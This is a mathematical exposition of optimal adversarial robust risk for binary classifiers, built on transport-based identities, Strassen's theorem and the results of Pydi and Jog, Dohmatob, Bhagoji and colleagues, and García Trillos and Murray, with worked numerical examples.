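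For general distributions, the proof approximates both classes ever more finely by distributions on finitely many points and applies the finite result to each approximation, with a threshold slightly above $2\varepsilon$. A subsequence of the resulting couplings converges to a coupling of the original classes. The pairs more than $2\varepsilon$ apart form an open set, and an open set cannot gain mass in the limit, so the transport cost of the limiting coupling is at most the largest surplus. The argument also shows that some coupling attains the infimum in the definition of $D$.

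### A classifier that reaches the bound

Given a closed set $A$, consider the classifier that gives label 1 on the enlargement $A^{\oplus\varepsilon}$ and label 0 everywhere else. The adversary cannot cause an error on a class 1 example in $A$, because the whole ball around it has label 1. At most a share $1-P_1(A)$ of class 1 is therefore exposed. A class 0 example is exposed only if it lies within $\varepsilon$ of $A^{\oplus\varepsilon}$, which puts it within $2\varepsilon$ of $A$. Adding up the two kinds of error gives

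$$R_\varepsilon(A^{\oplus\varepsilon}) \le \tfrac12\big[1 - P_1(A) + P_0(A^{2\varepsilon})\big].$$

By Strassen's theorem, we can choose $A$ to make the right side as close to $\tfrac12(1-D_\varepsilon)$ as we like. Together with the lower bound, this proves the identity. The budget appears twice because the classifier needs a margin of $\varepsilon$ around $A$ to protect class 1, and the adversary can push class 0 examples into that margin from a further $\varepsilon$ away.

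For the four points, $A=\{0,2\}$ gives the classifier that predicts class 1 from −1 to 3. Both class 1 points are safe, and so is the class 0 point at 9. Only the class 0 point at 1 is wrong, and it makes up a quarter of all examples, so the robust risk is 1/4. Protecting that point would require label 0 from 0 to 2, which exposes both class 1 points and raises the risk to 1/2.

### The point and the interval

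In the running example, with class 1 at 0 and class 0 uniform on [0, 1], the only coupling pairs every class 0 example with 0. The share of class 0 beyond $2\varepsilon$ is $1-2\varepsilon$ as long as the budget is at most 1/2, so

$$D_\varepsilon = 1-2\varepsilon, \qquad R^*_\varepsilon = \tfrac12\big(1-(1-2\varepsilon)\big) = \varepsilon \qquad (0\le\varepsilon\le\tfrac12).$$

For larger budgets $D$ is 0 and the lowest risk stays at 1/2.

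Strassen's formula gives the same value with $A=\{0\}$, since $P_1(A)=1$ and class 0 has mass $2\varepsilon$ within $2\varepsilon$ of 0. Enlarging $A$ by $\varepsilon$ gives the optimal classifier, which predicts class 1 from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. Under attack, it classifies all of class 1 correctly and misclassifies the class 0 examples below $2\varepsilon$. Half of these already lie in this interval, and the adversary moves the other half into it.

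Pydi and Jog give the lowest risk for this example at a budget of 3/4 as $\varepsilon/2 = 3/8$. That figure leaves out the class 0 examples that the adversary can push into the region with label 1. At this budget the adversary can move every example of both classes to the point 3/4, so no classifier has a risk below 1/2, which agrees with their theorem.

### How the two proofs differ

Pydi and Jog prove both halves of the identity with sets, and take Strassen's theorem as known. For a closed region $A$ with label 1, they define the shrunken region $A^{\ominus\varepsilon}$ as the points whose whole ball lies in $A$. These are the places where class 1 examples are safe, so the robust risk is

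$$R_\varepsilon(A) = \tfrac12\Big[1-\big(P_1(A^{\ominus\varepsilon}) - P_0(A^{\oplus\varepsilon})\big)\Big].$$

Every point within $2\varepsilon$ of the shrunken region lies in the enlarged one, so the difference in the inner brackets is at most $P_1(A^{\ominus\varepsilon}) - P_0((A^{\ominus\varepsilon})^{2\varepsilon})$. By Strassen's theorem, this is at most $D$. The other half uses the fact that enlarging a set and then shrinking it by the same amount gives a set that contains the original. This can fail in the reverse order. Under Euclidean distance, for example, shrinking a square and then enlarging it by the same amount rounds its corners.

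Bhagoji and colleagues let the adversary replace $x$ with anything in a set $N(x)$, so they do not need a distance. The cost of a pair is 0 if $N(x)$ and $N(y)$ have a point in common, in which case the two examples conflict, and 1 otherwise. The proof starts from an optimal coupling and uses its cyclical monotonicity, which means that swapping partners among finitely many of its pairs never lowers the total cost.

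This coupling determines which class 1 examples the classifier will protect. The protected set starts with all class 1 examples in pairs that cost 1. If a class 0 example conflicts with any example in the set, its class 1 partner is added, provided that pair costs nothing. This step repeats until there are no new examples to add. The classifier gives label 1 to everything the adversary can reach from the protected examples, and label 0 to the rest. It is therefore correct on the protected examples and on every class 0 example that conflicts with none of them.

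For the four points, the coupling pairs 2 with 9 at a cost of 1, so the construction starts from 2. Point 2 conflicts with 1, which is paired with 0. The classifier therefore protects 0 and 2, leaves 1 unprotected, and is correct on 9.

In this construction, each pair with cost 0 leads to one error, and each pair with cost 1 leads to none. If a class 0 example in a cost-1 pair conflicted with a protected example, one could follow the chain of conflicts back to its start and swap partners along the way to lower the total cost, which cyclical monotonicity rules out. The classifier's risk is therefore exactly half the mass of the cost-0 pairs.

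The result of Bhagoji and colleagues covers more kinds of attack and provides a classifier that attains the lowest risk, whereas Pydi and Jog's 2019 proof only provides classifiers that approach it. The longer proof does not check that its protected sets are measurable, although they come from projections, which need not be Borel sets. With finitely many points, measurability is not an issue, and the theorem is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem on matchings in graphs.

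### Where twice the budget comes from, and when it fails

A conflict occurs exactly when the two neighbourhoods intersect. In a normed space, two balls of radius $\varepsilon$ intersect exactly when their centres are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. If the centres are farther apart, the triangle inequality rules out a common point. Otherwise, their midpoint lies in both balls.

The formula can fail in spaces without midpoints, such as strings of bits. Suppose a pixel can only be 0 or 1, and is 0 in class 0 and 1 in class 1. At a budget of 0.5, $D$ is 0 and the formula gives a risk of 1/2, but a classifier that reads the pixel makes no errors. If the pixel could take any value between 0 and 1, the adversary could move both classes to 0.5 with the same budget. Bhagoji and colleagues likewise observe that an adversary with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 can make any two whole images identical,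 and the lowest risk is then 1/2.

When pixel values are whole numbers and the budget is measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the adversary can use only the whole-number part of the budget. The correct threshold is then twice that whole number.

| Budget | Twice the budget | Largest distance at which two values conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |

With a budget of 1.5, for instance, the adversary can move 0 to 1 and 3 to 2, but cannot make them meet. With a budget of 2, it can move both to 1, even though their midpoint is not a whole number.

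Only the lower bound can fail in this way. The classifier that predicts class 1 on $A^{\oplus\varepsilon}$ gives the upper bound in any metric space, because two moves of at most $\varepsilon$ never cover more than $2\varepsilon$. The optimal risk is therefore never higher than the formula's value, though it can be lower. Pydi and Jog state their 2022 version of the identity for all complete separable metric spaces, which include the two-valued pixel, so the statement is too general. Their proof replaces one enlargement by $2\varepsilon$ with two enlargements by $\varepsilon$, which can produce a different set when midpoints are missing.

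For attacks that do not correspond to a distance, the threshold may not be twice the budget. If the adversary can blank out up to $k$ pixels and the blanks remain visible, it can make two images identical only by blanking out the same pixels in both, including every pixel where they differ. The images therefore conflict only if they differ in at most $k$ pixels. If the adversary can instead repaint $k$ pixels in any colour, it can remove part of the difference in one image and the rest in the other, so images that differ in up to $2k$ pixels conflict. The cost that Bhagoji and colleagues use gives the right answer in both cases.

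### A cost that is not a distance

Unlike total variation, $D$ is not a true distance between distributions for any positive budget. It can be zero for two different distributions, and it violates the triangle inequality. Pydi and Jog show this with three classes, each concentrated at one of the points 0, $2\varepsilon$ and $4\varepsilon$. $D$ is 0 between the first and second, 0 between the second and third, and 1 between the first and third. The adversary can make either pair of neighbouring classes indistinguishable, so every classifier has a risk of at least 1/2 on them. It cannot make the two outer classes overlap, so a threshold at $2\varepsilon$ separates them without error.

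A weaker inequality does hold if the budgets add up:

$$D_{\varepsilon+\delta}(P,R) \le D_\varepsilon(P,Q) + D_\delta(Q,R).$$

To prove it, we join a coupling of $P$ and $Q$ to a coupling of $Q$ and $R$. If the endpoints are more than $2\varepsilon+2\delta$ apart, then the first step is longer than $2\varepsilon$ or the second is longer than $2\delta$.

Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, calls this cost adversarial total variation and notes that Harel and Mannor had already studied it in 2015 as the "perturbed variation". They wanted a version of total variation for statistical testing that tolerates small shifts between two distributions, and they proposed an algorithm that computes it by matching points.

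Readers who compare formulas need to watch the threshold, because Dohmatob charges for pairs more than $\varepsilon$ apart instead of $2\varepsilon$. His general result is the lower bound

$$R^*_\varepsilon \ge \tfrac12\Big(1-\inf_\pi \Pr[d(X,Y)>\varepsilon]\Big).$$

This is true in every metric space, even without midpoints, because the adversary can leave one example where it is and move the other onto it. But the bound can be far too low. If the classes lie at 0 and 5 and the budget is 3, the bound gives 0, while the adversary can move both classes to 2.5 and force a risk of 1/2. Dohmatob says the bound is exact in spaces with midpoints, but this example is on the real line, which has midpoints. The bound is exact there if the adversary may move each example by only $\varepsilon/2$, which is the size of the attacks in his theorem on midpoints.

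### When one class is more common

With priors $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$, the two classes carry different amounts of mass, and a coupling cannot pair all of it. A partial coupling pairs some of the mass of $\pi_0P_0$ with an equal amount of the mass of $\pi_1P_1$ and leaves the rest alone. The optimal robust risk is the largest amount of mass that a partial coupling can pair within $2\varepsilon$:

$$R^*_\varepsilon = \max_\gamma\ \gamma(\mathcal X\times\mathcal X),$$

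where $\mathcal X$ is the input space and $\gamma$ ranges over the partial couplings that use only pairs at most $2\varepsilon$ apart.

The lower bound works as before, since every unit of paired mass causes at least one unit of error. For the upper bound, Pydi and Jog extend Strassen's theorem to unequal masses. In their version, the smallest amount of class 1 mass that remains without a partner within $2\varepsilon$ is

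$$\sup_A\big\{\pi_1P_1(A)-\pi_0P_0(A^{2\varepsilon})\big\},$$

when class 1 is the less common class. The classifier that predicts class 1 on $A^{\oplus\varepsilon}$ then reaches the bound, by the same count of errors. They write the result as

$$R^*_\varepsilon = \pi_1\Big[1-\inf_{q\,\le\,(\pi_0/\pi_1)P_0} D_\varepsilon(q,P_1)\Big].$$

Here $q$ is a probability distribution made from part of class 0, the more common class. The adversary chooses the part that is easiest to confuse with class 1, with total mass equal to that of class 1, and the equal-prior cost applies to that part.

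Two special cases agree with earlier formulas. At budget zero, a partial coupling can only pair mass at the same point, so the maximum is the Bayes risk $\int\min(\pi_0p_0,\pi_1p_1)$. With equal priors, one can complete any partial coupling by pairing the leftover mass arbitrarily, as Dohmatob also shows, so the maximum is $\tfrac12(1-D_\varepsilon)$.

In the four-point example, only the class 0 mass at 1, which is $\pi_0/2$, can conflict with class 1, and it can conflict with any of class 1's mass. The lowest robust risk therefore depends on the priors and equals the smaller of $\pi_0/2$ and $\pi_1$.

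| Prior of class 0 | Class 0 mass at 1 | Class 1 mass | Lowest robust risk | An optimal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Label 1 from −1 to 3 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | Label 1 from −1 to 3 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Either of the two |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Always label 0 |

The risk here is highest when class 0 is twice as common as class 1, rather than when the priors are equal, because the conflicting masses match exactly at that ratio. For the point and the interval, the same reasoning gives a risk equal to the smaller of $\pi_1$ and $2\varepsilon\pi_0$ for budgets up to 1/2.

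### The adversary's best pair of distributions

Because the adversary can equally well choose new distributions $P_0'$ and $P_1'$ within $W_\infty$ distance $\varepsilon$ of the originals, the optimal robust risk is the outcome of a game in which the classifier commits first and the adversary responds. Suppose the order is reversed. The adversary commits to $P_0'$ and $P_1'$, and the classifier then achieves the Bayes risk for that pair, which is $\tfrac12(1-\mathrm{TV}(P_0',P_1'))$. The adversary's best choice is the pair with the smallest total variation. Pydi and Jog prove in 2022 that, in spaces with midpoints,

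$$D_\varepsilon(P_0,P_1) = \min_{\substack{W_\infty(P_0,P_0')\le\varepsilon\\ W_\infty(P_1,P_1')\le\varepsilon}} \mathrm{TV}(P_0',P_1'),$$

so the outcome is the same in either order.

$D$ cannot exceed any of these total variations, because we can chain three couplings, from $P_0$ to $P_0'$, from $P_0'$ to $P_1'$, and from $P_1'$ to $P_1$. The first and last steps each cover a distance of at most $\varepsilon$, so if the middle step pairs a point with itself, the two ends of the chain are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. We can choose the middle coupling so that it pairs different points with probability equal to the total variation between $P_0'$ and $P_1'$. The probability that the ends are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart is then at most that total variation.

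The converse uses the coupling that attains $D$. For every pair at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, the adversary moves both members to their midpoint, and it leaves all other pairs in place. No example moves by more than $\varepsilon$, and the members of a pair now differ with probability exactly $D$, so the total variation between the new distributions is at most $D$. With the four points, this attack moves 0 and 1 to 0.5 and leaves 2 and 9 in place. Each class then has half its mass at 0.5, so the total variation is 1/2 and the Bayes risk is 1/4, as before.

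The abstract of *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* describes the optimal robust risk as the "minimum Bayes error between a pair of distributions" in the two $W_\infty$ balls. The Bayes error is a minimum over classifiers, and the theorem takes the pair for which that minimum is largest, but the wording is easy to misread as a minimum over pairs. For the four points, the smallest Bayes risk over all pairs would be zero, since the adversary could leave the points where they are.

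Pydi and Jog prove that in Euclidean space, an optimal attack and an optimal classifier both exist for any priors. The two form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. In more general spaces with midpoints, their theorems guarantee an optimal attack only when the priors are equal. Pydi and Jog contrast their equilibrium result with earlier work in which the adversary is penalized for moving examples instead of facing a fixed limit, and in which no such equilibrium exists.

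The midpoint attack does not depend on the classifier, so the adversary can prepare it in advance and use it against any classifier. Dohmatob concludes that practitioners should train normally on data that they have already perturbed, instead of computing new attacks during training. The theorem does not fully support this advice, because a classifier can be optimal for the worst pair of distributions and still do badly against another attack. In the running example, the midpoint attack with a budget of 0.3 puts all of class 1 and 60% of class 0 at the point 0.3. A classifier that predicts class 1 only at that point achieves the Bayes risk of 0.3 on the perturbed data. If the adversary leaves class 1 at 0 but still moves 60% of class 0 to 0.3, the same classifier misclassifies all of class 1 and 60% of class 0, and its risk is 0.8.

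## Reading class separation from a robust risk value

The identity $R^*_\varepsilon = \tfrac12(1-D_\varepsilon)$ also gives $D_\varepsilon$ from the optimal robust risk. If that risk is 0.1, then $D_\varepsilon$ is 0.8, so no coupling can pair more than 20% of one class with points in the other within distance $2\varepsilon$. Usually, though, one knows only the robust risk of a particular classifier, which supports fewer conclusions because it may be well above the optimum.

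### Where the risk reaches 1/2 and where it leaves 0

The optimal robust risk is 1/2 if and only if $W_\infty(P_0,P_1)\le 2\varepsilon$. Pydi and Jog prove one direction with Strassen's theorem, but both directions follow from couplings alone. If $D_\varepsilon=0$, the coupling that attains it pairs points within $2\varepsilon$ of each other with probability one, so $W_\infty\le2\varepsilon$. If $W_\infty\le2\varepsilon$, the same compactness argument as for perturbation kernels gives a coupling that moves no mass further than $2\varepsilon$, so $D_\varepsilon=0$.

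The risk therefore first reaches 1/2 at a budget of $W_\infty/2$. For the three inputs at 0, 1 and 3, $W_\infty$ is 2, so this happens at a budget of 1. If class 1 lies at 0 and class 0 has a normal distribution, $W_\infty$ is infinite and the risk never reaches 1/2, so at every budget some classifier beats coin-tossing.

At the other end, a risk of 0 requires the supports of the two distributions to be at least $2\varepsilon$ apart. The support of a distribution is the smallest closed set that has probability 1. If the supports are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, every coupling puts all its mass on pairs of points more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, so $D_\varepsilon=1$ and the risk is 0. Now suppose a point $x$ in one support and a point $y$ in the other are less than $2\varepsilon$ apart. Any ball around either point has positive probability under the corresponding distribution. If the two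 balls are small enough, every point of one is within $2\varepsilon$ of every point of the other, so a coupling can pair some of their mass and the risk is positive.

When the distance is exactly $2\varepsilon$, the risk can be anything from 0 to 1/2. If the classes lie at the points 0 and $2\varepsilon$, the adversary moves both to $\varepsilon$ and the risk is 1/2. If they are uniform on $[-1,0]$ and $[2\varepsilon,2\varepsilon+1]$, the adversary can make only the endpoints 0 and $2\varepsilon$ coincide. These have probability zero, so the risk is 0.

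Total variation gives a lower limit at every budget. A pair that is more than $2\varepsilon$ apart is also a pair of different points, so $D_\varepsilon\le\mathrm{TV}$ and

$$R^*_\varepsilon \ge \tfrac12\big(1-\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)\big).$$

### What one classifier's success proves

Suppose that some classifier has robust risk $r<\tfrac12$ at budget $\varepsilon$. The optimal risk is at most $r$, so $D_\varepsilon$ is at least $1-2r$. Every coupling then pairs at least that share of the mass at a distance greater than $2\varepsilon$, and

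$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)\ge 1-2r, \qquad W_p(P_0,P_1)\ge 2\varepsilon\,(1-2r)^{1/p}.$$

The first inequality holds because total variation is never smaller than $D_\varepsilon$. The second rearranges a bound by Pydi and Jog, which follows from Markov's inequality. In any coupling, $d(X,Y)$ exceeds $2\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-2r$, so the average of $d(X,Y)^p$ is at least $(2\varepsilon)^p(1-2r)$. Taking the $p$-th root gives the bound.

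For example, let $r=0.26$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$. At least 48% of the mass must be matched with points more than 1 away, so total variation and $W_1$ are both at least 0.48, $W_2$ is at least 0.69, and $W_\infty$ exceeds 1. The bounds for total variation and $W_1$ agree only because $2\varepsilon=1$. If the risk were the same at $\varepsilon=2$, the bound on $W_1$ would rise to 1.92, while the bound on total variation would still be 0.48.

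The classifier also shows where the classes differ. Let $A$ be its region with label 1 and $A^{\ominus\varepsilon}$ the part of $A$ where class 1 examples are safe. The formula for robust risk gives

$$P_1(A^{\ominus\varepsilon}) - P_0(A^{\oplus\varepsilon}) = 1-2r.$$

$A^{\oplus\varepsilon}$ contains every point within $2\varepsilon$ of the safe part. In the example, the share of class 1 in the safe part is therefore 48 percentage points larger than the share of class 0 within distance 1 of the safe part. This is a stronger condition than a total variation of 0.48. Even if an adversary moves every input by up to 0.5, the total variation between the two altered classes remains at least 0.48.

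With unequal priors, it is best to use the error rates of the two classes separately. If the adversary can cause errors on a share $E_0$ of class 0 and a share $E_1$ of class 1, the argument for the lower bound on $R^*_\varepsilon$ gives $D_\varepsilon\ge1-E_0-E_1$, whatever the priors. If one has only the overall risk $r$, and $\pi$ is the prior of the rarer class, then $E_0+E_1\le r/\pi$ and

$$D_\varepsilon\ge 1-\frac r\pi.$$

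When 5% of all examples belong to class 1, a classifier that always answers 0 has a risk of 0.05, so that value doesn't show that the classes are separated. A risk of 0.01 implies that $D_\varepsilon$ is at least 0.8.

*Adversarial Classification* (García Trillos and Murray, 2020) keeps the form $\tfrac12(1-\text{cost})$ for unequal priors by coupling the labelled data with a copy whose labels are swapped. A pair has cost 1 if its labels differ or its inputs are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. The resulting cost gives the right risk, but it depends on the priors as well as on class separation. For example, two identical classes with priors of 0.95 and 0.05 have an optimal risk of 0.05, so the cost is 0.9 even though the classes are not separated.

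All these conclusions require the true robust risk or an upper bound on it. If an attack algorithm finds errors on 26% of the examples, the robust risk is at least 0.26, but a stronger attack might find more, so such a result cannot prove that the classes are separated.

### Why failure does not show overlap

A high robust risk may only reflect a poor classifier, such as one that always predicts 0 however far apart the classes are. Showing that the classes are close requires a coupling that pairs much of their mass within $2\varepsilon$, because such a coupling puts a lower bound on the robust risk of every classifier.

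Even an optimal robust risk of 1/2 does not imply that the classes share any inputs. Let class 0 be uniform on the fifty numbers 0.00, 0.02, …, 0.98 and class 1 uniform on 0.01, 0.03, …, 0.99. The total variation distance is 1, and a lookup table makes no errors on unperturbed inputs. But a coupling can pair each number in class 0 with the number 0.01 above it in class 1, so at a budget of 0.005 no classifier does better than chance. A fine enough grid gives the same result at any positive budget.

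However, the grid has to be chosen for the budget. For two fixed classes, the optimal risk falls to the Bayes risk as the budget goes to zero. This is because, for a closed set $A$, the enlarged set $A^{2\varepsilon}$ shrinks to $A$, so $P_0(A^{2\varepsilon})$ tends to $P_0(A)$, and by Strassen's formula $D_\varepsilon$ tends to the total variation. In the grid example, the risk is 0 at every budget below 0.005. Measuring the risk at smaller budgets can therefore distinguish interleaved classes from overlapping ones.

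A large Wasserstein distance does not guarantee a low risk either. Suppose class 0 lies at 0, while class 1 has 99% of its mass at 0 and 1% at 1,000. Then $W_1$ is 10 and $W_2$ is 100, because 1% of the mass has to move 1,000 units. But $D_\varepsilon$ is only 0.01 at all budgets below 500, and the optimal risk is 0.495.

This cannot happen to the same extent in a bounded space. If no two inputs are more than $B$ apart, and $B$ is larger than $2\varepsilon$, then

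$$D_\varepsilon \ge \frac{W_p^p-(2\varepsilon)^p}{B^p-(2\varepsilon)^p}.$$

To prove this, take the coupling that attains $D_\varepsilon$. A share $D_\varepsilon$ of its pairs is at most $B$ apart, and the rest are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, so

$$W_p^p \le D_\varepsilon B^p + (1-D_\varepsilon)(2\varepsilon)^p,$$

and solving for $D_\varepsilon$ gives the bound. It is close to exact for the example with the outliers. With $B=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, it gives $D_\varepsilon\ge9/999$, or about 0.009, against a true value of 0.01.

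The bound is weak when $B$ is large compared with $W_p$. Images with 784 pixels between 0 and 1 can be up to 28 apart in the $\ell_2$ norm. If two classes of such images had a $W_1$ of 8, the bound at a budget of 2 would be $D_\varepsilon\ge4/24$, which guarantees only that some classifier has a robust risk of at most 0.42.

### Both Wasserstein bounds on the running example

For the point and the interval, $W_1$ is 1/2, $B$ is 1, and the optimal risk equals the budget for budgets up to 1/2. The table compares this with what one could infer from $W_1$ alone.

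| Budget | Lower bound from $W_1$ | Optimal robust risk | Upper bound from $W_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The lower bound is useful only when $2\varepsilon$ exceeds $W_1$, and the upper bound only when $2\varepsilon$ is below it. Here $2\varepsilon$ equals $W_1$ at a budget of 0.25, where the bounds allow any risk from 0 to 1/2. A larger $p$ helps a little at high budgets. At a budget of 0.4, using $W_3$ raises the lower bound from 0.19 to 0.26, still far below the actual risk, which is also 0.4.

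Dohmatob found the lower bound independently, but with his threshold of $\varepsilon$ it gives no information at a budget of 0.4. He also derives bounds from how tightly each class clusters around a centre, and this idea works with the threshold $2\varepsilon$ too. Suppose that 99% of each class, its core, lies within 1 of the class's centre and that the two centres are 3 apart. Examples from different cores are then at most 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 apart, so at a budget of 2.5 they all conflict with each other. At most 2% of the pairs in any coupling involve an example from outside the cores, so the optimal risk is at least 0.49. Because the argument holds for any coupling, including one that draws the two examples independently, it doesn't require solving a transport problem.

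### The whole curve

The optimal risk equals the Bayes risk at a budget of zero, never decreases as the budget grows, and stays at 1/2 once the budget reaches $W_\infty/2$. If the classes consist of finitely many points, it rises in steps. For the three inputs at 0, 1 and 3, the risk is 0.3 until the budget reaches 0.5, where $a$ and $b$ begin to conflict. It then rises to 0.35, and jumps to 0.5 at a budget of 1, where $b$ and $c$ begin to conflict.

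At a budget of 0.3, the three-point example and the running example both have an optimal risk of 0.3. In the three-point example, all of this risk is Bayes risk, because the classes share inputs and the adversary cannot yet make any other inputs from the two classes coincide. In the running example, the Bayes risk is zero and the adversary causes every error. The two cases cannot be told apart from the risk at a single budget of 0.3, but their risk curves differ at every budget below that.

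The curve also gives a better bound on $W_1$ than any single budget does. The average of a non-negative quantity is the integral, over all thresholds $t$, of the probability that it exceeds $t$. For the distance in any coupling, this probability is at least $D_{t/2}$, so

$$W_1(P_0,P_1)\ \ge\ \int_0^\infty D_{t/2}\,dt\ =\ 2\int_0^\infty (1-2R^*_\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon.$$

In the running example, the right side is 1/2, the true value of $W_1$, while the best single budget, $\varepsilon = 0.25$, gives 0.25. For the three inputs, the curve gives 0.7, single budgets give at most 0.6, and the true value is 1. The curve's value is below the true value there because no single coupling is optimal at every threshold. One can replace $R^*_\varepsilon$ with the robust risks of real classifiers, which may differ from budget to budget, as long as any risk above 1/2 is counted as 1/2.

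### The slope at small budgets

How fast the curve rises from the Bayes risk depends on how much data lies near the decision boundary. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* splits the robust risk of a region $A$ into its ordinary risk and the mass in two strips along its boundary:

$$R_\varepsilon(A) = R_0(A) + \tfrac12P_0\{x\notin A:\ d(x,A)<\varepsilon\} + \tfrac12P_1\{x\in A:\ d(x,A^c)<\varepsilon\}.$$

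The strips contain the examples that the classifier gets right until the adversary moves them across the boundary. The inequalities are strict because the adversary's balls are open. The strips' total mass divided by $\varepsilon$ is called a nonlocal perimeter because it depends on the data throughout the strips, not only on the boundary.

If the boundary $\partial A$ is smooth and the densities are continuous, each strip has a width of $\varepsilon$ and its mass is roughly $\varepsilon$ times the integral of the class density along the boundary. The nonlocal perimeter then tends to the integral of $\rho = \tfrac12p_0+\tfrac12p_1$, the density of all inputs. The slope of the optimal risk follows from this. If $A_0$ is the region of the best classifier without an adversary, then

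$$R^*_\varepsilon = R^*_0 + \varepsilon\int_{\partial A_0}\rho\,dS + o(\varepsilon),$$

where $dS$ stands for surface area and $o(\varepsilon)$ for an error that becomes negligible compared with $\varepsilon$. In one dimension the integral is simply the sum of $\rho$ over the boundary points.

The risk cannot be higher to first order, because one can keep using $A_0$. To show that it cannot be lower, we need a result from *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (Bungert and Stinson, 2022). On a bounded domain where $\rho$ stays above some positive number, if regions converge as the budget shrinks, their nonlocal perimeters cannot end up below the weighted perimeter of the limit. The optimal regions have an ordinary risk of at least $R^*_0$, and they converge, along subsequences, to a region with exactly that risk. If several regions share the Bayes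 risk, the one with the smallest weighted perimeter determines the slope, provided its boundary is smooth.

In an example from García Trillos and Murray, class 1 is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and class 0 is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. Without an adversary, the best classifier gives label 1 between −2.57 and 1.24 and has a risk of 0.227. The density $\rho$ is 0.015 at the left boundary and 0.185 at the right one. The slope of the risk with respect to the budget is their sum, 0.2, so the predicted risk at a budget of 0.1 is 0.227 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.247.

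García Trillos and Murray also describe how the boundary itself moves. At the right end $b$ of the region with label 1, the optimal position satisfies

$$p_1(b-\varepsilon) = p_0(b+\varepsilon).$$

Moving $b$ slightly to the right protects the class 1 examples at $b-\varepsilon$ and exposes the class 0 examples at $b+\varepsilon$, and at the optimum the two effects cancel. In the example, both boundaries move outwards, towards regions with less data. At a budget of 0.1 they are at −2.83 and 1.31, and the risk is 0.247, as predicted. Leaving this movement out of the prediction introduces very little error, because near an optimum a small shift of the boundary changes the risk only to second order.

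In higher dimensions the boundary also tends to become shorter. García Trillos and Murray consider inputs that are uniform in a ball of radius 1, where an input at distance $s$ from the centre belongs to class 0 with probability $s$. In the plane, the best classifier without an adversary gives label 1 within radius 1/2 and has a risk of 1/4. Its boundary has length $\pi$ and the density is $1/\pi$, so the slope is 1. The density is the same everywhere, so the boundary has no sparser region to move to, but the circle still shrinks, because a smaller circle exposes fewer examples. At a budget of 0.05, the best radius is 0.437 and the risk is 0.299, close to the predicted 0.3. (The priors here are 2/3 for class 0 and 1/3 for class 1, and $\rho$ weights the densities accordingly.)

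These equations follow the boundary only while no region disappears or merges with another. Either can happen at larger budgets, and the optimal classifier then changes abruptly. García Trillos and Murray prove that in one dimension, under mild conditions, the equations give the true optimum up to some positive budget.

The slope formula can fail if the densities jump at the boundary. Let class 1 be uniform on [−1, 0] and class 0 uniform on [0, 1], so that $\rho$ is 1/2 on both sides of 0. The formula would give a slope of 1/2. But the threshold at 0 has a robust risk of $\varepsilon$, and no classifier does better, because a share $2\varepsilon$ of the mass can be coupled by pairing each class 1 example $x$ with $x+2\varepsilon$ wherever possible, so the slope is 1.

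Bungert and Stinson study the same two classes, and their limiting perimeter also corresponds to 1/2 when each class has prior 1/2. Shifting the boundary into one of the classes by more than $\varepsilon$ leaves mass in only one strip. They say that this reduces the cost, but by their own figures, which give each class a mass of 1, shifting the boundary from 0 by $\delta>\varepsilon$ raises the cost from $2\varepsilon$ to $\delta+\varepsilon$. The shift reduces the mass in the strips but adds at least as much in ordinary errors.

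### Minimum distances between classes

Two classes are $r$-separated if every example of one is at least a distance $r$ from every example of the other. (Some definitions require at least $2r$.) Since $r$ already stands for a risk here, we write $s$ instead. If the classes are $s$-separated, the optimal robust risk is 0 at every budget below $s/2$.

Separation also guarantees an accurate classifier whose score changes slowly. A function is $L$-Lipschitz if its values at any two points differ by at most $L$ times their distance. Let $S_0$ and $S_1$ be the supports of the two classes and define

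$$f(x) = \frac{d(x,S_0)-d(x,S_1)}{s},$$

with label 1 where $f$ is positive. The distance to a set is 1-Lipschitz, so $f$ is $2/s$-Lipschitz. On class 1 the second distance is 0 and the first is at least $s$, so $f\ge1$. On class 0, likewise, $f\le-1$. A move of length $\varepsilon<s/2$ changes $f$ by less than 1 and cannot change its sign, so the classifier is correct on every example and robust at every budget below $s/2$.

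A converse holds even if the score is Lipschitz only near the data. Suppose $f$ is at least 1 on class 1, at most −1 on class 0, and $L$-Lipschitz within distance $1/L$ of every example. Then $f$ is positive on the open ball of radius $1/L$ around each class 1 example and negative on the same-sized ball around each class 0 example. Balls around examples of different classes therefore cannot intersect, so in a normed space the classes are at least $2/L$ apart.

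A minimum distance is a fragile measure, because a handful of examples can determine it. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, use a more tolerant one. Their separation function $S(\delta)$ is the smallest probability mass that one has to remove so that the remaining examples of different classes are at least $\delta$ apart. For classes without overlap and an adversary with open balls, they prove that

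$$R^*_\varepsilon = S(2\varepsilon).$$

If a classifier is robustly correct on two examples of different classes, they must be at least $2\varepsilon$ apart, as in the proof of the transport identity. Conversely, if removing a set of examples leaves the two classes at least $2\varepsilon$ apart, then assigning label 1 only to the $\varepsilon$-balls around the remaining class 1 examples puts only the removed examples at risk.

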